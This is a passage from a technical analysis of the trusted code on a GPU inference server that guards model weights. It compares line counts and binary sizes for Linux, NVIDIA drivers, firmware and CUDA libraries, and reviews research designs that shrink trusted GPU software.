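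Nova, a newer Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, is much smaller. It is written in Rust, and cloc counts 114,347 lines of Rust in the entire 7.2-rc1 tree, so Nova must have fewer than that. Its directory of code for communicating with the GSP had about 4,400 source lines in 2026. But Nova is unfinished and cannot replace NVIDIA's driver on the example node. Like that driver, it relies on the GSP's closed firmware, which no line count includes.

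### What published counts leave out

Researchers who design small trusted systems often report their size as an achievement. The usual reference point is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel that does only the few jobs that need full privilege and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly when its developers published a machine-checked proof of its correctness in 2009. NVIDIA's driver source is roughly 125 times as large. But a microkernel does far less than Linux, so a working server built on seL4 would still need drivers and a serving program, some of which would have to handle the weights.

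A more recent example is Argos, a system for proving that a server computed correctly on encrypted data. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) describes Argos's TCB as a security monitor of fewer than 18,000 lines plus an application of about 50,000. The security monitor is the privileged program that isolates the application from everything else. Quoting only the 18,000 leaves out almost three-quarters of the trusted lines.

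Their definition also leaves out components that the inclusion test in the previous section would count. The TCB of Argos consists only of the monitor and the application. Drean and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly and that the security chip that signs its results has well-written cryptography. Their line count omits the CPU's microcode (the low-level code inside the processor that carries out complex instructions), the security chip's firmware and the compiler. The proof of seL4 likewise assumed that the compiler, hardware and assembly code were correct.

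*MicroHasTEE* (Krook, 2026) states more of these assumptions. It describes a system that runs Haskell programs on a microcontroller that separates secure from non-secure code. The system's guarantees hold only if the compiler toolchain, the runtime (the support code that Haskell programs need) and the hardware are all correct. However, the paper does not give the size of the toolchain.

These omissions understate the size of small systems by a much larger proportion than that of large ones. NVIDIA's driver source is about 65 times the size of the Argos monitor. A modern C compiler has millions of lines, so if both counts included one, the totals would differ by much less than a factor of two. That is a reason to tally build tools separately, as the inventory does, but the tally should still be filled in.

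The amount of code that must be trusted also depends on what the system protects. Argos protects the integrity of a computation, and all the data its application handles stays encrypted, so its trusted code can leave out components that can only leak data. The inference node has to keep plaintext weights secret, so it cannot leave out those components, and its designer could not simply adopt 18,000 lines as a target.

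### Source lines on the example node

The table gives the available counts for the example node. They apply to both configurations because each has one trusted Linux kernel and one copy of NVIDIA's kernel modules. The guest kernel in the confidential configuration may, however, load fewer drivers for physical devices. The three Linux rows are alternatives, so adding them would count the kernel more than once.

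| Component | Source lines | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, whole source tree | 28.4 million | cloc on Linux 7.2-rc1, with C, headers, assembly and Rust only |
| Linux, modules in the largest build | About 14 million, plus the core | More than 8,000 modules at the average size in *Klever*, from Linux 5.12-rc3 |
| Linux, modules in memory | 0.5 to 0.85 million, plus the core | 300 to 500 modules at the same average size |
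| NVIDIA kernel modules, including UVM | 1.17 million or somewhat more | Debian's count for version 555.58.02, with C, C++ and headers, for all five modules |
| vLLM, Python, OpenSSL, container tools and OVMF | Countable from public source | cloc on the installed versions, including the libraries that they load |
| CUDA libraries, GPU firmware and CPU microcode | No public source | Size in bytes instead |

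Line counts for Linux range from well under a million for the loaded modules to 28.4 million for the whole source tree. Counting the core kernel on a real node would raise the lower figure. A count of the code this server trusts should cover the running kernel and the modules it would load on demand. The whole-tree figure is useful for comparisons with published vulnerability counts, because the kernel's CVEs also cover the whole tree. Dividing the number of CVEs by the lines loaded on one server would make the code look many times more vulnerable than it is.

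## Estimating the size of closed drivers and firmware

NVIDIA does not publish the source code for its CUDA libraries or GPU firmware, so outsiders have to measure the compiled binaries. They can measure each binary's file size, amount of machine code, and number of functions.

A directory listing shows a file's size, but not how much of the file is machine code. Linux programs and some firmware use the ELF format, which divides a file into sections and lists the name, size and permitted use of each. The `readelf` tool prints this list, and adding up the sizes of the sections marked as executable gives the amount of machine code.

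Functions are easy to count if the file still has its symbol table, the compiler's list of names and addresses. Vendors often remove it, and then a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, has to guess where each function starts. Compilers also merge small functions into the ones that call them, so a binary usually has fewer functions than its source. According to threedots.ovh, NVIDIA's proprietary kernel driver has scrambled symbol names. This makes the functions harder to understand but shouldn't prevent counting them.

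File size can greatly overstate the amount of code. In *Gsp.bin in the installer. what is?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user listed the sections of the GSP firmware file from driver version 465.19.01. The file has 41.7 million bytes, of which 10.1 million are the main code section and 30.7 million are read-only data. A listing by threedots.ovh for version 515.43.04, released in May 2022, shows 9.7 million bytes of code in a file of about 40 million. Counting either file as all code would overstate the amount about fourfold.

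A data section can contain code for a different processor. The proprietary kernel driver's binary, for example, contains firmware for some of the GPU's other processors. The 29 million bytes of data in the 2022 GSP file could also include code for other processors, so the size of the code section is best treated as a minimum for the amount of code in the file.

The table shows how the contents of a file affect each measure.

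| Contents | File size | Code-section size | Number of functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed code | Too low | Too low or missing until someone unpacks it | Too low or missing until someone unpacks it |
| Encrypted code | About right | Unreliable without the key | Unavailable without the key |
| Embedded data | Too high | About right if the data has its own sections | About right |
| Code for several chips | Too high for any one chip | Too high for any one chip | Too high for any one chip |

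The 2022 GSP file supports several chip families, but the sections named after particular families contain only about 52 kilobytes of code, and the rest is in shared sections. A single GPU may not use all the shared code, because a shared section can contain functions that only one family needs.

Compressing a file is a simple way to test whether it is already compressed or encrypted. Ordinary code and text shrink a lot, whereas compressed or encrypted content barely shrinks. NVIDIA's package index for Ubuntu 26.04 gives the installed and compressed sizes of each package. In driver version 595.71.05, the package with the CUDA driver libraries shrinks to 19% of its installed size, but the firmware package shrinks only to 72%. Much of the current firmware is therefore probably compressed or encrypted, and a list of its sections might miss a lot of code.

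### Converting bytes to lines

A rough formula converts machine code to source lines:

L ≈ S / b

Here S is the number of bytes of machine code, b is the average number of bytes that one source line produces, and L is the estimated number of source lines. We have to get b from similar open code, ideally written in the same language and compiled for the same type of processor.

Suppose a closed driver has 20 MB of machine code, and similar open drivers have 5 to 15 bytes of machine code per line of source code (these numbers are invented). Dividing 20 million bytes by 15 and by 5 gives an estimate of about 1.3 million to 4 million lines.

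The threefold spread comes entirely from b, which depends on several things:

- **Compiler settings.** A compiler that optimises for speed may copy a small function into every place that calls it, which produces more bytes from the same source.
- **The processor.** Different processors need different numbers of bytes to encode the same operation.
- **Coding style.** One source line can contain a long calculation or a single brace.
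- **The counting rule.** Counting AMD's amdgpu driver with its headers would make b about a quarter of what it is without them.

NVIDIA's GSP firmware and open kernel modules are parts of the same driver, so the modules are a better basis for estimating the firmware's size than a generic range. In version 515.43.04, the precompiled objects for the core and display modules were 6.3 MB and 1.8 MB. Dividing their total by the 1.06 million source lines that Debian counted in the 535 branch gives about 8 bytes per line.

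This calibration is crude because the source count is for a later version and includes the UVM driver, which is not part of those two objects. The objects also contain some data, and the GSP is a RISC-V processor, while the server's CPU is x86. At 8 bytes per line, the GSP's 9.7 MB of code would correspond to 1.2 million lines. The full range of 5 to 15 bytes per line gives 0.65 to 1.9 million lines, which is safer to report. Using the size of the whole file by mistake would give 2.7 to 8 million.

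### Moving driver code onto the GPU

The GSP makes it hard to say whether a smaller driver means less trusted code. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP can take over initialisation and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the CPU. GPUs that support the firmware use it by default.

The two halves of the driver communicate by remote procedure call, which lets one program run a function in another. According to *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* in the Linux kernel documentation, the driver on the host puts a message in a command queue. The message contains the function's number and parameters. The GSP runs the function and writes the result to a second queue.

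This arrangement makes the code on the host look much smaller. In version 515.43.04, the core kernel-driver object was 44 MB in NVIDIA's proprietary flavour and 6.3 MB in the open one, according to threedots.ovh. The open flavour always uses the GSP, whereas the proprietary flavour could run without it. The display object, however, was slightly larger in the open flavour (1.8 MB against 1.5 MB).

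The sevenfold difference between the core objects overstates how much code moved, because the proprietary object included firmware for other processors and the proprietary driver also supported older GPUs that have no GSP.

An estimate would also have to add the GSP's firmware to the open driver. The firmware file was 39 MB, so the open object and the firmware together came to about 45 MB, almost the same as the proprietary object alone. The near-match is partly a coincidence, since both totals include a lot of data. But the GSP's main code section, at 9.7 MB, was larger than the entire open core object, so counting only the host's code would have missed more than half of the driver.

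Moving code to the GSP does not remove it from the TCB for the secrecy of the weights, because the GSP can access GPU memory. The TCB could even grow, since the host driver and the GSP firmware both need code to handle messages, and the GSP needs its own start-up code. The move may still improve security because a bug in the GSP's firmware does not directly give an attacker the host kernel's privileges, though an attacker who wants the weights may not need them.

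The example node cannot avoid this division, because NVIDIA supports Blackwell GPUs only with the open kernel modules, and those modules depend on the GSP. Confidential computing also requires the open modules. The 1.17 million source lines counted for NVIDIA's kernel modules therefore cover only the part of the driver that runs on the host in both configurations.

### Firmware collections and what one GPU loads

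Published firmware sizes usually cover a whole collection of files. In late 2023, during work on Linux 6.7, developers added 62 MB of GSP files to linux-firmware, the shared repository that Linux distributions get their firmware from. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* compared this with the 80 MB folder for AMD's amdgpu driver.

Both totals include firmware that a single GPU doesn't load. The AMD folder covered more than a decade of products, from old consumer graphics cards to Instinct accelerators. The NVIDIA files came from the 535 branch of the driver and covered three generations: Turing, Ampere and Ada. NVIDIA names each GSP file after a GPU architecture, though a file can support more than one, and a GPU needs only the file that supports its architecture.

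A collection can also contain several versions for the same GPUs. The interface between the driver and the GSP is not stable, so Phoronix expected later driver versions to need new files, and they soon did. *add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, a discussion that Tabi (2025) joined, concerned changes that let the open-source Nouveau driver use version 570.144 on those newer chips. Tabi later described the 535 files as deprecated for Nouveau. The total size of the NVIDIA folder may therefore include old firmware that a current driver would not load.

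A driver package contains firmware for just one driver version, so its size is a better upper limit. The figures here are converted to decimal megabytes:

| Driver version | Installed size of the firmware package | Package source |
|---|---|---|
| 550.163.01 | 62 MB | Debian |
| 580.142 | 106 MB | Debian |
| 595.71.05 | 103 MB | NVIDIA |

Support for more chips could explain some of the growth after the 550 branch, but package totals alone cannot confirm this.

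A single GPU loads a smaller amount. Courbot's *gpu: nova-core*, a set of changes proposed in September 2025 for the Nova driver, states that the data needed to start the GSP on an Ampere GPU takes up "dozens of megabytes" of the host's memory. The driver can discard most of it once the GSP is running. A B200 probably also needs tens of megabytes, but the Ampere figure is only a rough guide because the B200 starts up differently.

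The example node loads the same firmware onto eight GPUs. The count should include that firmware only once, because the copies contain the same code and the same bugs.

### CUDA and other user-mode libraries

The largest closed files on the node are loaded into the serving program's process. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) describes NVIDIA's CUDA, cuDNN and cuBLAS libraries as a core part of almost any machine-learning program that runs on GPUs. It adds that many such libraries were not originally designed for machine learning.

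In driver version 595.71.05, the package with the CUDA driver libraries takes up 428 MB when installed. It requires a second package, which contains NVIDIA's GPU compiler and takes up 94 MB. Neither includes cuDNN or cuBLAS, which NVIDIA distributes separately.

The serving program, vLLM, also relies on PyTorch, a machine learning framework. *MiniTensor* (2026) gives the size of the PyTorch 2.8.0 package for Linux as 887.9 MB. PyTorch is open source, so source lines are the better measure for most of it. But a serving program may load a precompiled version along with closed libraries, which a count of PyTorch's own source would miss.

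Converting bytes to lines does not work for these libraries. At 5 to 15 bytes per line, the CUDA driver package would contain 29 to 86 million lines, or about one to three times as many as the whole Linux source tree.

*Flashlight* (2022), a paper on a smaller machine-learning framework, gives binary sizes and line counts for two large ones. PyTorch had a 527 MB binary and about 1.8 million lines of code, or roughly 290 bytes per line. TensorFlow had a 768 MB binary and 1.3 million lines, or about 590 bytes per line. At these ratios, the 428 MB of CUDA driver libraries would correspond to only 0.7 to 1.5 million lines. The highest of all these estimates is more than 100 times the lowest, so it is better to report the size in bytes and leave the line count blank.

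The high ratios have several likely causes. A framework may contain the same GPU program compiled separately for several generations of chip. C++ compilers can also generate many versions of one function from a single template. *Flashlight* counted lines only in the core components of each framework, while the binaries may include other libraries. GPU programs are probably not the only cause, because TensorFlow still had about 700 bytes per line without its tensor library, which performs the numerical operations.

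Measuring only the code sections would remove some of this excess, but it would also leave out GPU programs, which libraries usually store in data sections because the CPU cannot execute them. These programs process the weights on the GPU, so they belong in the TCB. A careful measurement should report CPU and GPU code separately, and count GPU code only for the chip in the server.

An operator can find out which libraries the serving program has loaded by reading the Linux file `/proc/<pid>/maps`, where `<pid>` is the process ID. The file lists the libraries in the process's memory and marks the executable parts. This is much more precise than adding up packages, although the list can change if the program later loads another library.

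Package totals are still useful for finding software that nobody meant to trust. NVIDIA's package for fifth-generation NVLink, which the B200 uses, requires Fabric Manager, a 44 MB package for servers whose GPUs communicate through NVSwitch chips. The NVLink package also requires a 255 MB telemetry package and 176 MB of firmware management tools. Whether this software counts as trusted code depends on where it runs and with what privileges.

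### Code that outsiders cannot size

Some trusted code never appears in a file that outsiders can measure. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, when a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts, the FSP first runs code from read-only memory inside the chip. It then checks and starts firmware called FMC, which checks and loads the GSP's firmware.

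Outsiders can measure the FMC and GSP files because the driver supplies them. NVIDIA built the first code in the chain into the chip and does not distribute it as a file, so outsiders cannot measure it. It is probably much smaller than the GSP's firmware because it does less, but every later check depends on it, and nobody can replace it once the chip has left the factory.

CPU microcode is also hard to size, because the updates that CPU makers distribute contain changes to code already in the chip and do not show how much microcode there is in total. The server's boot firmware and the software of its management controller are easier to size, because server makers usually publish complete update images. If no image is available, the capacity of the flash chip that holds the firmware is an upper limit on its size.

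An inventory should list code of unknown size as "unknown" instead of leaving the cell blank. A blank cell is easy to read as zero, which would make the least visible parts of the TCB look like the smallest.

### Closed binaries on the example node

The table gives the available binary sizes for the example node. NVIDIA uses the same user-mode driver whichever kind of kernel module is installed, and both configurations need the open modules, so most rows apply to both. The sizes should not be added together, because some are for whole packages and one is for a single code section.

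| Component | Binary size | Driver version | Estimated source lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware for all supported chips | 103 MB | 595.71.05 | No reliable estimate |
| GSP main code section | 9.7 MB | 515.43.04, before the B200 | 0.65 to 1.9 million |
| CUDA driver libraries | 428 MB | 595.71.05 | No reliable estimate |
| GPU compiler library | 94 MB | 595.71.05 | No reliable estimate |
| cuDNN and cuBLAS | Measure the installed files | Depends on the serving program | No reliable estimate |
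| Fabric Manager, if it runs in the trusted part | 44 MB | 595.71.05 | No reliable estimate |
| Server boot firmware and management-controller software | Size of the maker's update image | Depends on the server | Depends on how much of the image is code |
| Built-in FSP boot code | Unknown | Fixed in the chip | Unknown |
| CPU microcode | Unknown in total | Depends on the CPU | Unknown |

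## Reachable code, and designs that remove code from the trusted base

A line count includes all the code that a server trusts, but an attacker can usually run only part of it. According to *A Reliable and Practical Approach to Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (2018), some kernel functions run only while the kernel starts up or shuts down, and many others stay in memory without ever running.

Idle code can still be dangerous, though. Attackers exploited the Linux vulnerability CVE-2013-2094 through `perf_event_open`, a system call (a request from a program to the kernel). The web server Apache never makes this call in normal service, but an attacker who controls a program on the same machine can. Reachable code is the code that an attacker can cause to run, which is usually more than what runs in normal service and less than what is in memory.

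How much code is reachable depends on where the attacker starts. On the example node:

- A user who sends prompts can reach the parts of vLLM that parse and schedule requests, and the network code beneath them.
- An attacker who controls another program on the ordinary node, such as a monitoring agent, can reach the kernel's system calls. If that program may open the GPU's device files, the attacker can reach NVIDIA's driver too.
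- A hostile host can reach the code in a confidential VM's kernel that handles virtual devices and shared memory.

Research on kernel attack surfaces often assumes that an attacker has hijacked an application and wants the kernel's privileges. Its results may be of little use in assessing the security of the weights when the hijacked application is vLLM, which already holds them.

### Call graphs and traces

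One way to estimate reachable code is to build a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. A static analysis tool builds the graph without running the code, starting from the functions that receive an attacker's input. The alternative is tracing, which records every function that runs while the server handles a realistic load.

The two methods can give quite different answers. In this invented C function, `ops->copy` is a pointer that each GPU driver sets to its own copying function:

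```c
int handle(struct gpu *g, struct req *r)
{
    if (r->size > MAX_SIZE)
        return reject(r);
    return g->ops->copy(r);
}
```

Suppose the kernel contains three such drivers but the server has hardware for only one. A static tool may be unable to tell where the pointer leads, so it counts five functions, which are `handle`, `reject` and all three copying functions. A trace of normal service records only `handle` and one copying function, because well-behaved programs never send oversized requests. An attacker can trigger those two and can easily trigger `reject` as well by sending an oversized request, for a total of three.

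Real GPU drivers have the same structure. The graphics code they share calls each vendor's driver through device-specific pointers, according to *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025).

Overcounting is safer if the aim is an upper limit on the code an attacker can reach. But static tools can also miss code, for instance if they ignore pointers or cannot read assembly. An attacker who has already corrupted memory and can redirect the processor might be able to use almost any code in memory, and neither method accounts for this.

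A call graph becomes a number by adding up some property of the functions in it:

A = Σ μ(f), for every function f in R

Here R is the set of functions reachable from the attacker's starting points, and μ(f) is a property of function f, such as its number of source lines or past CVEs. If μ(f) is 1 for every function, A is the number of reachable functions. The choice of μ matters less than the choice of R, which depends on the assumed attacker and on how the tool handles pointers.

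Kurmus and colleagues used a measure of this kind to test whether a kernel built for one job exposes less code. They ran a server's normal workload and traced which kernel functions it used. Their tool then identified the configuration options those functions depended on and produced a configuration with little else enabled. For real server workloads, this reduced the kernel's attack surface by about half or more.

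They used the trace to select whole features rather than to delete every function that had not run. This makes the method less fragile, because a feature's error handling stays in the kernel even if no error occurred during the trace. But the kernel could still lack a feature that the workload uses once a month, so the trace also has to cover maintenance jobs and failures.

Inference nodes are good candidates for tailoring because they do one job on known hardware. But tailoring would not change NVIDIA's driver, because the kernel's configuration options do not control what goes into a driver from outside the Linux tree.

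### Counting the ways in

Another approach counts the entry points an interface exposes and ignores the code behind them. The simplest version lists the calls that a driver offers to ordinary programs. This is quick and repeatable, but it treats a call that returns the driver's version number the same as one that lets a program write to GPU memory.

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, weighted the entries to deal with this problem. They measured three kinds of resource that an attacker can use: methods, which receive or send data; channels, such as network connections; and data items, such as files. Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it, and the attack surface is a set of three totals:

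(Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i))

The letters m, c and i stand for methods, channels and data items, d for damage potential and e for effort. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and its effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs to call it. As an example with invented scores, suppose a method that runs with full administrator rights has a damage potential of 5. If anyone can call it, the effort is 1 and the method contributes 5, but if only administrators can, the effort might be 5 and the contribution falls to 1.

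These scores come from an analyst's judgement, so the totals are mainly useful for comparing similar systems scored by the same person. The metric also doesn't measure code quality, so a well-tested parser and a terrible one contribute the same amount if they have the same privileges and access rules.

GPU drivers make it difficult to decide what counts as one entry in an interface count. Linux programs control many devices through a single system call, `ioctl`. Metzger and colleagues explain that a program passes `ioctl` an open device file, a request number and often a pointer to a data structure. The request number selects the function the driver runs, and each driver defines its own numbers and structures. A list of system calls therefore shows one entry for what may be dozens of driver functions.

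In NVIDIA's open driver source, one request carries a structure with a second command number, which selects among many hundreds of control functions. A hypothetical driver with 40 requests, one of which could pass on 2,000 commands, would have one entry if counted by system call, 40 by request and 2,039 by command. Only the last count describes what an attacker could try, and it still leaves out the parameters, which is where malformed input goes.

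The reachable code also extends into the GSP's closed firmware, where outsiders have no source code to build a call graph from. The best available substitute may be to list the messages that the open driver can send to the GSP and note which ones an application can trigger.

### Four ways to shrink the trusted GPU software

Several research groups have redesigned GPU software so that less of it has to be trusted. One motive is phone security. Metzger and colleagues cite Google's count of nine Android privilege-escalation zero-days in 2023, four of them in GPU drivers. Attackers used these flaws to gain higher privileges before fixes existed.

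*Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) moved much of a driver into a library inside each application. Metzger and colleagues at the University of Cambridge moved a driver into a separate process. *GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2022) replaced the driver with a small program that repeats recorded GPU work. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) kept the driver but surrounded it with software that checks its actions.

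| Design | Trusted code before | Trusted code after | Speed | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider, Radeon version | 55,000 lines | 36,000 lines | About the same or slightly faster | Radeon HD 6450, an old desktop card |
| Glider, Intel version | 39,000 lines | 24,000 lines | Not reported | Ivy Bridge, built into the CPU |
| Cambridge driver | 3,209 lines in the kernel | 4,511 lines in the kernel | 7.9% slower on average for GPU computing | Arm Mali G76, a mobile GPU |
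| GPUReplay, Mali version | 45,000-line driver and 48 MB runtime library | 2,800 lines | 20% faster on average | Arm Mali G71, a mobile GPU |
| Honeycomb | About 1.5 million lines | 82,738 lines | From 11% less to 27% more running time | AMD RX 6900 XT, a desktop card |

Each row uses its source paper's definition of what is trusted. None of the tests used a data-centre GPU or split a model across several GPUs, and three of the five GPUs have no memory of their own. The largest language model tested had 124 million parameters, whereas Qwen3.5 has 397 billion.

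### Moving driver code out of the kernel

A GPU driver starts up the hardware, manages memory and jobs for applications, and isolates those applications from each other. Glider keeps start-up and isolation in the kernel and moves management into a library that each application loads, where a bug can harm only that application. Amiri Sani and colleagues built both parts from the existing Linux drivers. To make the comparison fair, they first removed as much code for other GPU models as they could from the original drivers.

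The design cuts the trusted lines of code by 35% for the Radeon GPU and 38% for the Intel GPU, or by 47% and 43% if header files are excluded. About half of the remaining trusted code controls displays. Amiri Sani and colleagues kept it in the kernel because setting a display mode involves voltages and clocks, and a hostile program with that access might damage the GPU. An inference node needs no display, so the design could reduce the trusted code in a data-centre driver further.

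They also counted the calls that the trusted part offers to applications, which fell from 56 to 9 on the Radeon and from 68 to 7 on the Intel GPU. The improvement is much smaller than these reductions of 84% and 90% suggest, because one of the new calls, `access_register`, reads or writes any GPU register on an approved list. If the list had 200 registers, that single call would cover 400 operations. The code behind it is simple, since it only has to check the list and carry out the request, but the number of calls doesn't measure how simple the code is.

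Glider matched the original driver's speed on large matrix multiplications and beat it on small ones, because the application calls a library instead of the kernel. But the library uses a lot of CPU time because it repeatedly checks memory to see whether the GPU has finished. CPU use rose from 54% to 75% in one graphics test and from 42% to 72% in another.

Glider removes almost no code from the TCB for the secrecy of weights. Its library runs inside the application, which is the serving program on the example node, so the library stays in the TCB, as CUDA's libraries do. Glider does take privileges away from the code, which protects the kernel and any other applications that share the GPU.

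The Cambridge design also takes privileges away from the driver, but it keeps one shared driver in its own process. Metzger and colleagues started with Panfrost, an open-source driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. They left two parts in the kernel: a small component that manages the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory the GPU can access, and a restricted interpreter that runs short programs to respond to urgent signals from the GPU. They also wrote a general framework that connects the kernel to drivers outside it.

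This gave them 41% more kernel code than the original driver had. The framework has 2,669 lines, the interpreter 1,020 and the page-table component 822. Metzger and colleagues point out that several drivers could share the framework. If a second driver of the same size used the framework and interpreter, the kernel would contain 5,333 lines instead of 6,418. For a driver as large as NVIDIA's, a few thousand lines of framework would add little by comparison. The amount of kernel code would depend on how much of the driver's page-table code had to stay in the kernel.

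The process that holds the driver still creates GPU buffers and submits programs to the GPU. An attacker who controlled that process could probably make the GPU copy weights out of a buffer, so the process would also stay in the TCB for weights. Metzger and colleagues' design seems well suited to its goal of stopping attackers from gaining the kernel's privileges.

The average slowdown of 7.9% covers a range from 0.1% to 48.2%. Metzger and colleagues explain the spread with a simple model in which the added running time is roughly

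s × t

where s is the number of programs submitted to the GPU and t is the extra time per submission. Suppose an application makes 10,000 submissions and each takes 20 extra microseconds (again, invented numbers). That adds 0.2 seconds, which is 20% of a one-second job but only 0.2% of a job that takes 100 seconds. The worst results came from benchmarks that submit many short programs and wait for each one to finish.

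The 7.9% overhead is not a reliable estimate for a B200. The researchers used an experimental Arm machine and enabled only one CPU core to make the comparison fair. A language model can run many short GPU programs for each word it generates, which would increase the overhead. But Amiri Sani and colleagues note that some NVIDIA GPUs have a separate command queue for each process, so an application may be able to submit work without going through the driver each time.

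The Cambridge group also tested a version that uses CHERI, a processor design in which hardware limits the memory each pointer can reach. This version reduced the average slowdown to 6%, but the Intel processors in the example node do not support CHERI.

### Removing the driver from the machine

Park and Lin's GPUReplay removes code from the deployed machine. A developer runs a neural network once on a machine with the full GPU software, while a recorder inside the driver saves the register accesses and memory contents that the GPU needs. The deployed machine has only a replayer, which loads the saved memory, repeats the register accesses and supplies new input. The replayer doesn't need to translate programming interfaces, generate GPU code or manage memory dynamically, which account for much of the original software's size.

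The 50-kilobyte figure in the paper's subtitle is for a version that runs on a Raspberry Pi 4 without an operating system. Another version runs in TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors. Its replayer has about 1,000 lines of code but depends on a trusted operating system of 300,000 lines, so the trusted code for that version is about 300 times the size of the replayer.

Park and Lin list nine CVEs that their design eliminates:

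| What the design removes | Where this applies | CVEs | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU runtime library in the application | All deployments | CVE-2014-1376, CVE-2019-5068, CVE-2018-6253 | Running an attacker's code, unauthorised memory access, a frozen application |
| GPU driver | In TrustZone, or where the replayer is the device's only GPU software | CVE-2017-18643, CVE-2019-20577, CVE-2020-11179, CVE-2019-10520, CVE-2014-0972 | A leaked memory address, a kernel crash, reading and writing kernel memory, exhausted GPU memory, corrupted kernel memory |
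| Fine-grained sharing of the GPU | In TrustZone, or alongside ordinary GPU software | CVE-2019-14615 | Leaked application data |

The list is based on GPUReplay's design, since absent code cannot have an exploitable bug, and not on attacks that failed against it. Some of the CVEs concern Qualcomm and Intel GPUs, but Park and Lin built replayers only for Arm and Broadcom GPUs. The nine CVEs are examples chosen from a much larger number, as Park and Lin count 46 in GPU software for 2020 alone. At least two of the nine affect only availability, so they would not matter for the secrecy of weights.

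The replayer adds a trusted checker, which confirms before each run that the recording uses only permitted registers and memory. The checker cannot determine whether the recorded computation is the right one, so an attacker who tampered with the developer's machine might produce a recording that copies weights into the network's output. The full GPU software has moved from the server to the developer's machine, so it belongs in the separate tally for build tools.

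Recordings can also contain the weights, because developers can choose to save an input buffer's contents, and Park and Lin give a network's parameters as an example. Such a recording would need the same encryption and key management as the weights.

On average, replay was 20% faster than the original software on the Mali GPU and 5% slower on the Broadcom one. It also started much sooner. But it works only if the network runs the same sequence of GPU jobs for every input, one job at a time. Many image-recognition networks do this. A language-model server groups requests of different lengths as they arrive, so it would probably need many recordings and a program to choose between them. Park and Lin think the idea could extend to GPUs with their own memory, but they expect more complex traffic with the CPU and larger recordings.

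### Putting the driver behind a checker

Honeycomb leaves the large GPU driver running but tries to remove the need to trust it. The application runs in a confidential VM together with a small monitor that has more privilege than the VM's Linux kernel. The driver runs in a second VM, above another monitor that inspects every command the driver sends to the GPU. This monitor makes sure, for example, that the driver never gives two applications access to the same private memory.

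Honeycomb also has a validator that works out, before a GPU program runs, the range of addresses each memory instruction could use. It rejects the program if any address might fall outside the permitted region. The validator can usually prove that an access such as `a[i]` is safe when `i` has known limits. It cannot do this for `a[b[i]]`, where the address depends on a value in memory, so the developer has to add a runtime check. The language model BERT needed no such checks, and a small GPT model needed 44.

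Mai and colleagues deliberately kept the validator simple. A more powerful one could have used a theorem prover (software that checks mathematical proofs), but they note that Z3, a well-known prover, has about 525,000 lines, more than six times as many as all of Honeycomb's trusted code. Because the validator reads machine code, the TCB also excludes the compiler that produced the GPU programs, though it still includes the compiler that built the validator.

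Their table of trusted code has four parts:

| Part of Honeycomb | Lines |
|---|---|
| Monitor in the application's VM | 9,839 |
| Monitor and sandbox for the driver | 9,376 |
| Validator | 12,299 |
| Support code for the Rust language | 50,864 |

These add up to 82,378, not the stated 82,738, probably because of two swapped digits. The claimed 18-fold reduction is relative to a system with about 845,000 lines of core Linux for x86 processors, 608,000 lines of AMD's driver and 51,000 lines of shared graphics code. This comparison excludes AMD's 397,000 lines of user-mode software, which would raise the ratio to 23.

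The count also omits the GPU's firmware, which remains in Honeycomb's trusted base. The main code of NVIDIA's GSP firmware was estimated earlier at 0.65 to 1.9 million lines. Adding that much to both totals would reduce the ratio from 18 to between 1.7 and 2.9. AMD's firmware may be a different size, but including it would still reduce the ratio.

If the Linux kernel in the application's VM can read the plaintext weights while the serving program loads them, it belongs in the TCB for weights, although Mai and colleagues exclude it. Their monitor checks what passes between the application and the GPU, which would not stop the kernel from reading the weights. The prototype also ran the driver's sandbox in an ordinary VM instead of the planned confidential one, because the researchers had trouble connecting the GPU to a confidential VM.

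With the checkers, Mai and colleagues found five security-relevant bugs in AMD's driver while modelling the GPU's correct start-up sequence. The driver's developers confirmed the bugs, and Linux 5.19 included the fixes. A line count would not reflect this benefit of the design.

Honeycomb slowed the BERT language model by 2% and did not slow the small GPT model. But encryption reduced the peak transfer rate between CPU and GPU from 10.63 to 2.20 gigabytes per second, because a single CPU core did the encrypting. At those rates, copying 400 gigabytes of weights would take about three minutes instead of 38 seconds, which is tolerable if the server loads the model once and runs it for days.

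Adapting Honeycomb to the example node would be a large project. The validator handles machine code for one family of AMD GPUs, and NVIDIA publishes much less about its GPUs' machine code. The monitors would also need to cover the NVLink traffic between eight GPUs, and the code added for this would increase the size of the trusted base.

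## Counting published vulnerabilities by component

Two people can easily get different totals when they count a component's entries in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, because organisations disagree about which bugs deserve an entry and there are many ways to filter the entries.

### How a CVE comes to exist

The research contractor MITRE started the CVE list in 1999 to give each vulnerability one shared name. Most entries now come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations allowed to assign CVE numbers within an agreed scope. NVIDIA is the CNA for its own products. For example, GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, lists NVIDIA as the assigner of CVE-2025-23285, a flaw in its software.

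A CVE record usually begins when an employee or an outside researcher reports a flaw to the maker. The maker confirms it, reserves a CVE number, writes a fix and then publishes the record, often alongside a security bulletin. The record names the affected products and versions and describes what an attacker could do.

The year in a CVE number does not reliably show when the entry became public. GCVE lists four entries from January 2026, including CVE-2025-33218, that have 2025 numbers.

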